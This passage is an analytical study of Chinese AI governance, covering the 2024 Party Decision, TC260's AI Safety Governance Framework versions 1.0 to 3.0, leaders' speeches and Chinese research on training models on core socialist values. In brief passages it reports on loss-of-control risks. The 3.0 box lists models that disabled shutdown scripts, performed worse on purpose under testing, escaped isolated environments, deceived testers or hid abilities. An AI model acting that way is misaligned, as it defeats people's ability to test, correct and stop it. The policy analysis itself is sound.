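CnAISDA now plans to advance research on testing and promote safety standards, but its members do the technical work. Graylin and colleagues include Triolo's assessment of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable member. He found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors. Testing for catastrophic risk therefore still depends largely on the developer's cooperation, whereas a Chinese chatbot must pass a test of its political answers before the public can use it.

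## The 2024 Party decision and the AI Safety Governance Framework

The Interim Measures and the Global AI Governance Initiative have different authors, audiences and legal force, so it is not surprising that they list different values. Two other official documents are a better test of the three readings because each covers both political content and the control of AI. One is a decision on reform that the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted in July 2024. The other is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued in a new version every September since 2024.

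### The Third Plenum Decision

The Central Committee, the Party's leading body between congresses, holds several full sessions, or plenums, in each five-year term and often uses the third to set out economic reforms. The Third Plenum of July 2024 adopted a Decision with sixty items in fifteen parts. The Decision lists AI among the strategic industries that the state should develop and covers its governance in two other places.

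Item 40, in the part on culture, calls for better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI (完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制). It also calls for managing news publicity and online opinion as one system. Two items earlier, the Central Committee asks for better institutions to cultivate core socialist values. Item 51 is in the part on national security but is about public safety. It calls for an oversight system for AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度) and also covers disaster relief, industrial accidents, food, medicines and biological hazards.

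The decision therefore groups generative AI with the news media, as a source of content, and AI safety with floods and contaminated food. In item 51, anquan mostly means safety from accidents, even though that part of the decision as a whole is about security.

The drafters did not name an agency for either task. The Party's Propaganda Department leads work on culture and ideology, and the CAC enforces the Party's line online. Many bodies share responsibility for public safety, including the emergency management ministry and the food and drug regulators. But the clause just before the one on AI safety covers cybersecurity, which is also part of the CAC's job. The CAC therefore has a claim to both passages, and we cannot explain the difference between them simply by saying that censors wrote one and engineers the other.

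The layering reading explains part of this. Drafting groups assemble such decisions from the proposals of many departments, which could produce two passages that nobody linked. However, Xi led the drafting and the Central Committee approved the whole text, so the leadership at least accepted the separation. The two-audience reading explains less, since the state published the Decision in English, including its items on ideology.

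After a plenum, the Party publishes a study guide that explains the new wording to its officials. According to The Economist's *Is Xi Jinping an AI Doomer?* (2024), the 2024 guide said that China should give up unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety, that AI must always be controllable because it would decide the fate of all mankind, and that regulators should act before harm occurs.

The study guide is for cadres, who do not need reassurance about China's intentions, so it is fairly good evidence that the language of human survival is not only for foreigners. It is weaker evidence of what officials believe, because it teaches them what to repeat. It also supports only half of the synthesis reading, since officials may sincerely worry about losing control of AI without thinking that core socialist values are a form of human values.

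The Central Committee did not specify what the oversight system would look like. In 2025 Geopolitechs observed that the CAC had not hurried to issue new binding rules after its measures on generative AI, and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates of the Framework.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists the risks of AI, proposes technical and governance measures to address them, and ends with advice for developers, service providers and users. It divides the risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, and those that arise when people use it.

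The framework places political risks among the risks of using AI. Generated content can threaten national security and "ideological security", and states or groups can use AI for "cognitive warfare", which includes interfering in other countries' "internal affairs", "social systems, and social order". That wording closely follows the Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework also lists the risk that social media bots could gain the power to set the public agenda.

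The last risk the framework lists is loss of control, in which AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". TC260 classed this as an ethical risk, alongside social prejudice and changing attitudes to employment and fertility. The countermeasures for that group are to screen data and outputs for discrimination and to fit AI in key sectors with emergency controls, neither of which would do much against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

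The advice for users is more concrete. Government departments and operators of critical infrastructure should make sure that AI works "under human authorization" and stays subject to human control. Here the humans in control are the people who run the system, whereas the Initiative leaves vague who they are.

Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, gave loss of control much more prominence. TC260 added a governing principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, and a supporting appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, the Shanghai researcher, called the change a "major leap" because the aim had widened from preventing risks to also keeping the technology under human control.

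According to Sheehan and Singer, the appendix puts human control first. The drafters recommend that developers build it into the critical stages of a system so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, they suggest one-click controls and circuit breakers that halt the system. These suggestions are still brief, but unlike the 2024 measures they address the danger itself.

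Sheehan and Singer also find that the drafters said more about weapons, now acknowledging that ordinary training data can contain knowledge useful for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that extremists might retrieve it through AI. Their remedy, that developers keep sensitive data of this kind out of training, was already in Version 1.0.

According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the drafters added a third class of risk, derivative risks, for effects on society such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. They also graded risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale, and rearranged the advice by stage of development and use. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, but it wrongly says that version 1.0 already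 included derivative risks.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the drafting bodies included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with separate headings for AI agents and robots |
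| Place of loss of control | Last of the ethical risks | A governing principle and the first item in an appendix | A governing principle, with examples of models evading control |
| Grading | Grades for systems, in outline | Five levels of risk | Five levels of risk |
| Appendix on trustworthy AI | No | Yes | Yes |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box on models that disabled shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of an isolated environment into real systems. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may not be able to foresee or control the speed and direction of its development. These passages are much more specific than the 2024 speculation about self-awareness.

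The drafters revised the principles too. In 2024 they promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026 they had added risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). The opening statement of principles in version 1.0 includes a pledge to safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests. The corresponding statement in version 3.0 omits the pledge and calls for research on agreed rules for catastrophic risks.

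### Whose values the Framework means

In the first version, TC260 asked developers to find "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" so that "value and ethical risks" stay controllable. Elsewhere it said AI development should align with a people-centred approach and the principle of AI for good. A propaganda official and a safety researcher could both accept these phrases while interpreting them differently.

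Jiang paraphrases the 2.0 appendix's call for value alignment, but the paraphrase cannot show whether the Chinese and English lines match in the bilingual text the CAC published, or whether only one version mentions ideology or socialist values.

The Chinese text of version 3.0 is clearer. A passage on training data warns that false or biased material affects a model's value alignment (影响模型价值观对齐). The model then becomes less accurate and less trustworthy, and may even produce unlawful information (违法信息). Engineers use the same Chinese term for value alignment, 价值观对齐, and here it appears in a document from the CAC's standards committee.

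The passage concerns a model's output. Unlawful information in China includes fraud and obscenity, but also content that the 2023 Measures prohibit, such as attacks on the socialist system. A developer who reads "value alignment" here would think of cleaning data and passing the CAC's content tests, and would have little reason to think of a machine that resists shutdown.

The drafters use other terms for that danger. They describe models that deceive their testers or take system permissions without authorisation as "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期), and they call training a model to absorb safety rules "safety alignment" (安全对齐). English-speaking researchers would often call all of this alignment. In this passage, at least, "value alignment" is a term about content, though a few sentences are too little evidence for a sharp distinction, and the appendix may use the term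 more broadly.

The drafters also criticize closed models because the vendor alone designs the safety mechanisms, with opaque rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. The obvious targets are American companies that do not release their models. The complaint applies just as well to registered Chinese chatbots, whose users cannot adjust their political tuning.

### The Framework in English

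The English text of version 1.0 of the Framework mentions "ideological security" in the first of its application risks. Officials who wanted to hide the political half of their agenda from foreigners would have had reason to leave it out there.

The framework also kept its political content after it began to emphasize catastrophic risks. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the risks in version 3.0 include cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity and unlawful information that threatens the state's ideological security. The commentator points out that American proposals concentrate on how powerful a model is. He thinks China sees the danger as technology escaping the order of state and society, and counts American export controls among the threats. TC260 had included such controls since 2024, when it warned in English that "certain countries" might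 cut off supplies of chips and software.

The English text of version 1.0 does not mention core socialist values. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, the phrase is also missing from the principles and from the passages on value alignment and on models that evade control, which weakens the two-audience explanation that it was dropped in translation. The same committee's 2025 standard for chatbots lists violations of core socialist values first among the risks. The committee seems to keep the phrase for documents that companies must satisfy to open a service, and to use broader terms in a general catalogue.

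The translation looks rushed. The English table of contents of version 3.0 translates 衍生, the word used for derivative risks, as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next. A team carefully managing foreign impressions would probably have noticed the inconsistency.

### Who the Framework is for

Sheehan and Singer ask whether the Framework is mainly diplomacy or guidance for China's own bureaucracy. Its warnings about catastrophe may be for show if it is diplomacy, but if it is guidance, Chinese companies can expect standards and perhaps regulations to follow.

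There is some evidence that diplomacy was a motive for the AI Safety Governance Framework. In version 2.0, the drafters say they wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments. Both versions call for international cooperation.

Their evidence on the other side is what TC260 did next. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry out the Framework, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content are now in force. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. They also cite the domestic launch, and conclude that the Framework is meant primarily for Chinese readers while showing other countries a "Chinese approach" they might follow.

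The standards are the strongest evidence in this case, because a government that only wanted to impress foreigners could have stopped at the English translation. The choice of venue is weaker evidence, because a document launched at home can later be used in diplomacy.

PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the day after version 3.0 of the Framework was released, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about American researchers' fears of extinction. He called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and cited the new Framework as part of China's response. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) had already presented version 2.0 to English readers of Science and Technology Daily as guidance for the world.

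Chinese audiences heard about version 3.0 in the same week. On state television, in CCTV's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the Framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a ruler for measuring companies. He said companies should therefore measure themselves first, and that those that follow the Framework will also earn their customers' trust. A website run by the Party's Propaganda Department reposted Jin's People's Daily notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Jin did not mention ideology and talked about people-centred AI, controllability and benefit to humanity, much as Guo did to the foreign press.

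So Sheehan and Singer are probably right about the main audience, but officials have not kept a separate message for the other one. This counts against the version of the two-audience reading in which Beijing speaks of human survival abroad and political security at home. The same document covers both subjects, and officials led with human control both at home and abroad.

A weaker version of this reading is still possible, in which officials publish one long catalogue of risks and let each audience find what it cares about. A foreign delegate turns to the passages on weapons and shutdown, and a content regulator turns to the passage on unlawful information. Eisenberg's theory of strategic ambiguity would cover this only if officials wanted the effect. The Framework offers no evidence that they did, and any catalogue with dozens of risks has some readers who turn straight to the ones that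 concern them.

### A shared view or a compiled list

Both agendas appear in one text, but it is hard to tell whether its drafters see them as one. A catalogue of risks can list privacy, discrimination and biological weapons together without any theory of how they are related. TC260 gave ideological security and loss of control separate headings, and in version 1.0 it did not connect them.

The drafting process also suggests that the framework is a list of separate concerns. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements to version 2.0 include government-linked technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Each could contribute the risks it knew best. This is layering inside one document. Finding both agendas under the CAC's guidance therefore does not refute the layering reading, because an agency that consults many specialists can accumulate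 their concerns as easily as a government can accumulate its agencies' texts.

The principle on loss of control has a different history. A Xinhua commentary of July 2026 quotes Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to guard against abuse. Two months later, TC260 copied that passage almost word for word into version 3.0, ending with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. Layering predicts copied phrases, but this passage came from the top of the system and replaced anything the specialists might have written. It also moved from a speech before an international audience into guidance for Chinese companies, which would have been odd for a central body to allow if it were assigning one vocabulary to foreigners and another to domestic readers.

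The best support for the synthesis reading concerns control rather than values. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". If officials think this way, ideological security and human survival are two parts of one problem, because in both cases a machine does something that those in charge did not authorise. Wang Yingchun's commentary makes a similar connection by grouping national security with humanity's survival. But the inference from human control to Party control is Sheehan and Singer's, and no drafter appears to have written it down. A Party official would also have to explain why Party control is the Chinese form of human control, which is no easier than explaining why socialist values are the Chinese form of human values.

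The appendix on trustworthy AI offers another way to connect the agendas. According to the OhmyNews commentary, the principles in version 3.0 include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to have to take sides. That right would appeal to governments caught between Washington and Beijing, though it is of little use to a software company in Hangzhou. If sovereignty and value alignment are both conditions of trustworthy AI, a natural interpretation is the sovereignty variant, in which a model should follow the values of the country where it operates.

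The framework does not settle whom a model should obey. Version 3.0 lists refusing users' instructions among the behaviours that depart from expectations, alongside deceiving testers and hiding abilities. Yet TC260's standard for chatbots requires a model to refuse forbidden questions. The two demands are compatible only if the developer's and the state's instructions outrank the user's, so that refusing a user is acceptable when the developer or the state requires it and a warning sign in other cases. Any AI company has to rank instructions somehow. TC260 has not said how it ranks them, although a developer told to keep AI under human control would need to know whose instructions take priority.

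## Speeches on AI to foreign and domestic audiences, 2024 to 2026

TC260 drew part of its 2026 Framework from a speech Xi gave in Shanghai two months earlier, so speeches can end up in guidance for Chinese companies as well as in diplomatic records. They also allow comparison across audiences, because the same leader may talk about AI to foreign delegates one month and to the Party's top officials another. If he picks his values to suit his listeners, the two speeches should differ.

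### The Łódź study of UN speeches

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło's policy brief for the University of Łódź, in Poland, covers only speeches to foreign audiences. They collected 794 documents from the website of China's mission to the UN, all Chinese texts of diplomats' speeches from 2024 and 2025. Using text-coding software, they assigned passages to seven themes: development, society, economy, governance, AI, security and the military, and "hegemony/West". Of the 8,451 coded passages, 322 (3.8 percent) were assigned to AI and 2,764 (almost a third) to development.

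They then counted how often a passage about AI also belonged to another theme. Of the 412 overlaps, 165 (40 percent) were with development, and they concluded that Chinese diplomats present AI mainly as part of a story about modernisation and growth.

The 40 percent is less striking than it looks, because these diplomats bring up development whatever the subject. The table's middle column, calculated from the study's counts, shows how the overlaps would divide if mentions of AI coincided with each theme in proportion to how often the theme occurs.

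| Theme | Share of passages not about AI | Share of AI's overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| Society | 23.9% | 8.7% |
| Security and the military | 23.7% | 13.1% |
| Governance | 7.9% | 29.4% |
| Economy | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.9% | 1.7% |

References to development are only slightly more common than usual in the AI passages, while references to governance are nearly four times as common as expected. The AI passages therefore stand out for their talk about rules and institutions. References to security are much less common than usual, although the Security Council's work on wars and ceasefires probably inflates the general figure.

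Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło call the "deliberate use of normative ambiguity" the central feature of what China says about AI at the UN. Chinese diplomats repeat phrases such as "fairness", "inclusiveness" and "benefiting all humanity" but rarely define them, and they avoid discussing surveillance, data governance and enforcement. This lets China win support, especially from developing countries, without making legal commitments or opening its domestic policy to outside scrutiny.

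That may well be true, but the counts are not evidence for it. None of the seven themes concerns values or vagueness, so the counts would be the same if the diplomats had defined every term they used. The conclusion is based on selected quotations and the researchers' judgment of them.

The study also has no domestic speeches to compare, so it cannot show that Chinese listeners hear something different. It doesn't include other countries' speeches either, and China is not the only country to use vague language at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one AI resolution led by the United States and another led by China. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American resolution as "more general".

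The evidence of intent is weaker still. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło have no drafts, instructions or interviews, and infer the purpose of the ambiguity from its usefulness. Diplomats can benefit from a vague phrase that they inherited, or that they chose because 193 governments would not agree on a precise one. The researchers also worked from the Chinese texts, while most foreign delegates follow these speeches through interpreters or in English. Testing how the wording affects foreigners would require those versions.

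Some of the omissions are less complete than the study suggests. It lists cross-border data flows among the missing subjects, but the action plan that Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced in one of the speeches it quotes promises to promote the "orderly and free cross-border flow of data". The study also reports that Chinese diplomats boast about domestic ethics codes and rules on generative AI, which makes it less likely that the omissions are meant to keep foreigners from examining them.

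### Wang Yi on "one's own values"

Wang Yi spoke on 25 September 2024 at a meeting on AI that China and Zambia hosted during the UN General Assembly. More than 80 countries and international organisations sent senior representatives. In the official English version, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024), he said, "Making judgments based solely on one's own values would only create division". Geopolitechs translates the Chinese more literally as "using one's own values as the sole criterion for judgment", which has much the same meaning.

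This sentence comes close to the sovereignty variant, but Wang said it under the heading of multilateralism, just after calling for a UN mechanism in which every country takes part. He seems to have been criticising groups of like-minded governments that write AI rules together and expect others to follow. He was not discussing what a chatbot should say. Geopolitechs summarises his words as an objection to governance standards based on a single set of values, which goes somewhat beyond what he said.

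The principle would still protect the Interim Measures, because a foreign government that condemned them by liberal standards would be relying solely on its own values. It would protect other governments from Chinese criticism in the same way. China acts consistently with the principle as long as it demands core socialist values only on its own territory.

Wang did not mention the common values of all humanity in his speech, although he praised the Global AI Governance Initiative, which lists them. If he had wanted a warm but empty phrase for foreign delegates, he could have taken this one from an approved text. He told them instead that China makes sure AI is "always under human control".

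The official English differs most from the Chinese on global rules. In Geopolitechs' translation, Wang says that there is "only one system and one set of rules in the world", with the UN at its core. In the official English, he says only that the UN is at the centre of "the system and the rules of multilateralism". The change removes an apparent tension between insisting on one set of rules and objecting, in the sentence about values, to one set of values.

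The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, a different document from the capacity-building plan that Wang announced, continued the practical emphasis. People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026) lists safety and controllability as the plan's core principles. According to *Trends in Global AI Governance* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, a shift from statements of principle to institutions, training and projects began with this plan.

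### Xi in Shanghai

Xi returned to values a year later, at the opening of the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told foreign guests that "we must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". The 2023 Initiative had asked only that AI development accord with those values. Xi was now talking about the values of the AI itself, which is closer to what engineers mean by alignment, though he did not use that word.

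Xinhua's Chinese text, 要用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能的价值观, uses 价值 (values) for what humanity shares and 价值观 (value outlook) for what AI has, a distinction lost in English. Some Party theorists insist on this distinction. On their view, Chinese developers could give a model a socialist outlook and still claim to have built it from shared values. This would fit the synthesis reading, but 价值观 is also the everyday Chinese word for anyone's values, so the speechwriters may not have intended one.

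Just before his sentence on common values, Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of each country's culture. A European listener could take the common values as a minimum that every model must meet, including Chinese ones, while a Chinese regulator could take the uniqueness of national cultures as permission to tune models to national values. Xi did not say whether common or national values should prevail if they conflict.

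Xinhua published the full Chinese text at 12:52 that day and the English at 17:40, so Chinese readers saw the line about common values first. Officials have not reserved the phrase for export. The translation does shift the emphasis in places:

- In Chinese, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). In English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".
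- The Chinese aim is AI that is safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). In English it is "safe, secure and controllable", so anquan appears twice and reliability not at all.
- The Chinese has China contributing "Chinese solutions" (中国方案) to the world. In English it simply contributes to global governance.

The first change resembles the reversed word order in CnAISDA's name, which also puts safety first for foreigners. It is fair evidence that translators adjust the balance between safety and development for foreign readers. They left the sentence about values intact.

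### Xi at home

Fifteen months earlier, on 25 April 2025, Xi had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. It was their first on AI since 2018. The public record is a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". He spent most of his speech on chips, basic research, data and industry, and said that AI could be an international public good for all humanity. The summary mentions neither core socialist values nor the common values of all humanity.

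Xi was speaking about AI here to the most domestic audience possible and apparently felt no need to bring in socialist values, which fits poorly with a simple two-audience reading.

Some of Xi's language for foreigners also came from this session. He told the Politburo to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies, and later recommended the same three measures to the world in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialists' comments, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI describe the wording as new in 2025, although earlier Chinese documents on ethics and emergency planning had referred to similar mechanisms. This part of China's safety language started at home, so it is hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners.

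Some of the language may have come from abroad. Singer, writing in the same collection, thinks Xi borrowed "public good" from international statements on AI safety, including one issued in Venice in 2024. If so, the phrase is a minor example of localisation. But Chinese diplomats call many things public goods, and Kevin Neville, another contributor, attributes the phrase to China's wider diplomacy.

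Like anquan, "controllable" has more than one meaning. Xi used it to describe AI whose risks people can manage. He also used it in 自主可控, a phrase about chips and software that DigiChina's editor explains as independence from troublesome foreign suppliers. In Shanghai he asked all countries to keep AI "under human control", but when he turned to China's own policy a few minutes later, he went back to "controllable" and did not say who would do the controlling.

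Xinhua's summaries are public, and their writers choose what to include. Paul Triolo notes that leaders use these sessions to send signals to industry and the bureaucracy. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, was struck by how prominent international cooperation was in the text, and suspected that the Politburo was presenting its concerns partly for outsiders. Xi did not name the risks he had in mind. As Wagner and Zhou point out, China's existing rules dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, so a regulator could take "safe" to cover all three.

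Seven months later, on 28 November 2025, the Politburo held another study session, this time about online content. According to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Xi credited the Party with strengthening "mainstream values" on the internet. People's Daily reported that he called on officials to vigorously promote core socialist values (大力弘扬社会主义核心价值观).

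| Occasion | Listeners | Subject | Values that Xi named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Politburo | Developing and supervising AI | Neither list |
| November 2025 | Politburo | Online content | Mainstream values; core socialist values |
| July 2026 | Foreign delegates | Global AI governance | Common values of all humanity |

The April and November speeches had the same speaker and audience and differed only in subject. So Xi mentions core socialist values when he is talking about what Chinese people read online, not whenever his audience is domestic. Whether he mentions the common values does seem to depend on the audience, but these three speeches cannot prove it, because the subject changed too. A better comparison would be a speech in which Xi told foreigners what values a Chinese chatbot should have.

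Another possibility is that different departments drafted Xi's two speeches, each using its own vocabulary, as the layering reading would predict. A computer scientist lectured the Politburo before the April speech, and a law professor did so before the November one. The Party does not disclose who drafts the speeches.

The Chinese wording suggests that the difference is not purely accidental. In November Xi spoke of shaping (塑造) cyberspace with mainstream values, and in Shanghai of shaping AI's values with the common values of all humanity. He had earlier instructed officials to steer algorithms with "mainstream value orientation". In all three sentences, leaders apply a set of values to a technology. Wan Xinrong (2024), a Marxism scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, interprets the earlier instruction as a way to guide algorithms with core socialist values, and finds three aims in it: leadership,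 management and power over public discourse.

Somebody appears to have kept a familiar formula and changed the values in it for Shanghai. That fits the two-audience reading better than the idea that each office just repeats its own phrases. But Xinhua published the new version in China within hours, so whoever made the change was not hiding it. The sovereignty variant can also explain the change, since it applies China's values to China's own internet and the world's values to the world's AI.

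### A propaganda official on algorithms

Shortly after the November session, Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department, wrote in Study Times, the newspaper of the Party's main training school, that the authorities should "strengthen value guidance over algorithms" and make sure that technology helps to spread core socialist values. *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025) quotes him in translation.

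Grey predicts that credit scores, job searches and school software will reward people who conform. Zhao's quoted words are narrower. They concern what algorithms spread, which suggests recommendation feeds and perhaps chatbots, and they mostly repeat Xi's older formula. But they confirm that propaganda officials at home treat the values of algorithms as a matter of content.

Party officials read both Zhao's text and the one from the April session, so the audience was roughly the same and cannot explain why the vocabulary differs. Zhao, a propaganda official, put socialist values at the centre, while Xi, who discussed AI mainly as an industry, left them out. It is harder to say whether the difference comes from the author or the subject, since propaganda departments exist to deal with content. The answer matters little for the layering reading, because an agency's job gives it both its subjects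 and its phrases.

### Different speakers to foreign audiences

Chinese officials, journalists and academics who address foreigners also differ in their wording. In the August 2026 article in People's Daily's English edition, Chen Shangwen and Gu Yekai went through Xi's four points from Shanghai one by one and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. Under the point about civilisations, they quoted Confucius on harmony without uniformity and described a translation centre in Malaysia, but omitted Xi's sentence about shaping AI's values. If the common values were the centrepiece of a campaign aimed at foreigners, the Party's own newspaper would presumably have included them.

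Yao Xu and colleagues, whose Fudan report accompanied a forum at the Shanghai conference, do use the engineers' term 价值对齐, but in a third sense, to mean fair representation of cultures, which has little to do with either censorship or machines that escape control. They write that the way developers train models makes global "value alignment" hard to achieve. Of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, only about 1,500 have enough digital text for training, and the leading models learn mostly from English and a few other Western languages. Their training therefore leaves out the experience of many poorer countries, which leads to mistakes when hospitals or courts use the models.

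In their proposals, the Fudan researchers also make an argument on which the sovereignty variant depends. They want governments to agree on red lines for intolerable risks, including the loss of control over highly autonomous systems, and to guarantee that people keep the final say. On matters such as privacy and jobs, they would let countries with different ethical preferences set their own policies. The researchers are not officials, however, and do not mention political speech among the matters that each country should settle for itself, although a Chinese regulator could easily add it.

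Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, came closest to joining the two vocabularies in a speech at a UN event in Xi'an. Fudan's centre for AI governance published it on 27 August 2026 as *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026). Sun repeated Xi's line about common values and explained it in terms of sovereignty, saying that AI should not merely reflect one country's culture and must respect the sovereignty of all. He also gave his foreign listeners examples of how China keeps AI safe, reliable and controllable, starting with the Interim Measures for generative AI.

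Sun did not mention that Article 4 of the Measures requires services to uphold core socialist values. On the two-audience reading, he was presenting a content rule to foreigners as a safety rule. But he named the law, which anyone can read in English, and Chinese diplomats have listed domestic rules at the UN for years. He may not have noticed any gap between the rule and his description of it. The Chinese heading for this part of his speech is anquan. An English listener hears "safety" and would have to look up the Measures to find the socialist values.

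## How Chinese models are trained on values and how they behave

Foreigners can learn some of what the Interim Measures require of a chatbot by questioning one. Researchers in Hong Kong, Australia and the United States have asked Chinese models about morals and politics, often in both Chinese and English. Chinese scientists have also published methods for teaching values to models, in enough detail for outsiders to see whose values they use.

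### From twelve values to 250,000 rules

In *CVC* (2025), Wu, Shen and colleagues present a collection of more than 250,000 short moral rules, which they later renamed C-VARC. Most of these researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which helped draft the national content standard. Several also belong to a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment". Superalignment means keeping systems more capable than people aligned with human aims. At least some Chinese scientists therefore work on both kinds of value alignment.

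They start with the Party's twelve core socialist values and divide them into 50 narrower ones, drawing on published literature and rounds of expert consultation. Then they collect rules, each of which must combine a judgment with an action, such as "Raiding ancient tombs is immoral behavior."

About 27 percent of the initial rules came from two English-language collections, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus. Wu and colleagues had Qwen, Alibaba's language model, discard rules that did not fit the Chinese framework or had nothing to do with values. This filtering and the removal of duplicates left 11 percent of the first collection and 34 percent of the second. Qwen produced the other initial rules from Chinese texts. More than half of all the rules came from a web crawl that covered the discussion sites Zhihu and Tieba, the People's Daily and Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's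 study app.

Forty annotators then checked a sample of 36,000 rules. They removed 1,980 that were unrelated to values and rewrote the 204 that conflicted with the Chinese value system. For example, a rule that approved of ideas for paying surrogate mothers became one that calls surrogacy illegal and seriously unethical. Qwen applied the same criteria to the remaining rules.

Many of the resulting rules would be uncontroversial anywhere. One under harmony is that rulers should care for their people and not harm them, and one under civility is that supporting Hitler is wrong. Some entries are hardly values, such as one under prosperity praising a merger of financial regulators.

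Qwen writes each test as a situation based on a rule, with several possible responses. For harder cases, Wu and colleagues created 404,505 moral dilemmas by pairing conflicting rules on the same topic. They gave 10,998 of these to 17 models, and at least two models chose differently in 65 percent of them. The models did not always divide by country. When a duty to fellow citizens conflicted with equal treatment of foreigners, Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, GPT-4o and Llama put citizens first, while DeepSeek, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini favoured equal treatment.

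A later version of the paper uses the rules for training. A DeepSeek model receives a rule and writes a question that a user might ask. It then answers the question without seeing the rule, and a smaller model learns from 5,000 of these questions and answers. Llama scored about 66 percent on a Chinese test of morality after this training, compared with about 53 percent after training on questions written from only the name of a value. Qwen scored 86 percent, compared with 83.

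The corpus therefore determines which situations the smaller model is trained on, while the values in the answers come from DeepSeek. Showing DeepSeek the rule when it answered did not improve the overall score. So the method teaches Chinese values by copying them from a model that already has them. It improves the score on a moral test that draws heavily on Confucian ethics, which differs from socialist values.

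### Mainstream human values from Chinese sources

Wu and colleagues first say it is crucial for models to align with "mainstream human values", then base their whole framework on core socialist values. They support the move from one to the other with an experiment rather than a philosophical argument like Zhang Sanyuan's.

They wrote 170 situations on surrogacy, drugs, prejudice, firearms, politics and suicide. In each one, a model could choose a response based on a C-VARC rule, one based on a rule from the English-language collections, or one that matched neither. They report that seven models chose the C-VARC response in more than 70.5 percent of cases, and five Chinese annotators in at least 87.5 percent. They conclude that this confirms the corpus's "universality".

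The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because many of the competing rules were absurd. "Do not sell drugs" was paired with "It's fine to sell drugs", and the models preferred the Chinese rule on this theme 99.6 percent of the time. The headline figure of 70.5 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet also doesn't match the detailed results, where its scores on the six themes average 63 percent.

Only the politics theme tests anything distinctively socialist. It pairs rules for and against communism, such as "Pursuing communism should be respected" and "It is bad to live under communist rule." Doubao chose the C-VARC response 86 percent of the time, the same as the Chinese annotators' average, and DeepSeek chose it 80 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Llama chose it 47 percent of the time, Claude 29 percent and Gemini 25 percent. Qwen, which had filtered and written much of the corpus, chose it only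 39 percent of the time. The agreement between models that Wu and colleagues call universal is mostly about drugs, guns and suicide.

Still, the researchers treat socialist values as partly an instance of human ones. They took rules about friendliness and integrity from the English-language collections, assuming that Chinese people and foreigners largely share them. For democracy, civility and the rule of law they used Chinese sources, even though democracy is on both of the leadership's lists.

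This is some evidence that Chinese scientists sincerely connect the two kinds of value, as the synthesis reading supposes. They also named core socialist values openly in English, which would be odd if they wanted to keep the phrase from foreigners. But they are scientists seeking publication, and by "universality", a word a careful Party theorist would have avoided, they may mean little more than that their dataset is useful outside China.

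### Teaching a model China's position

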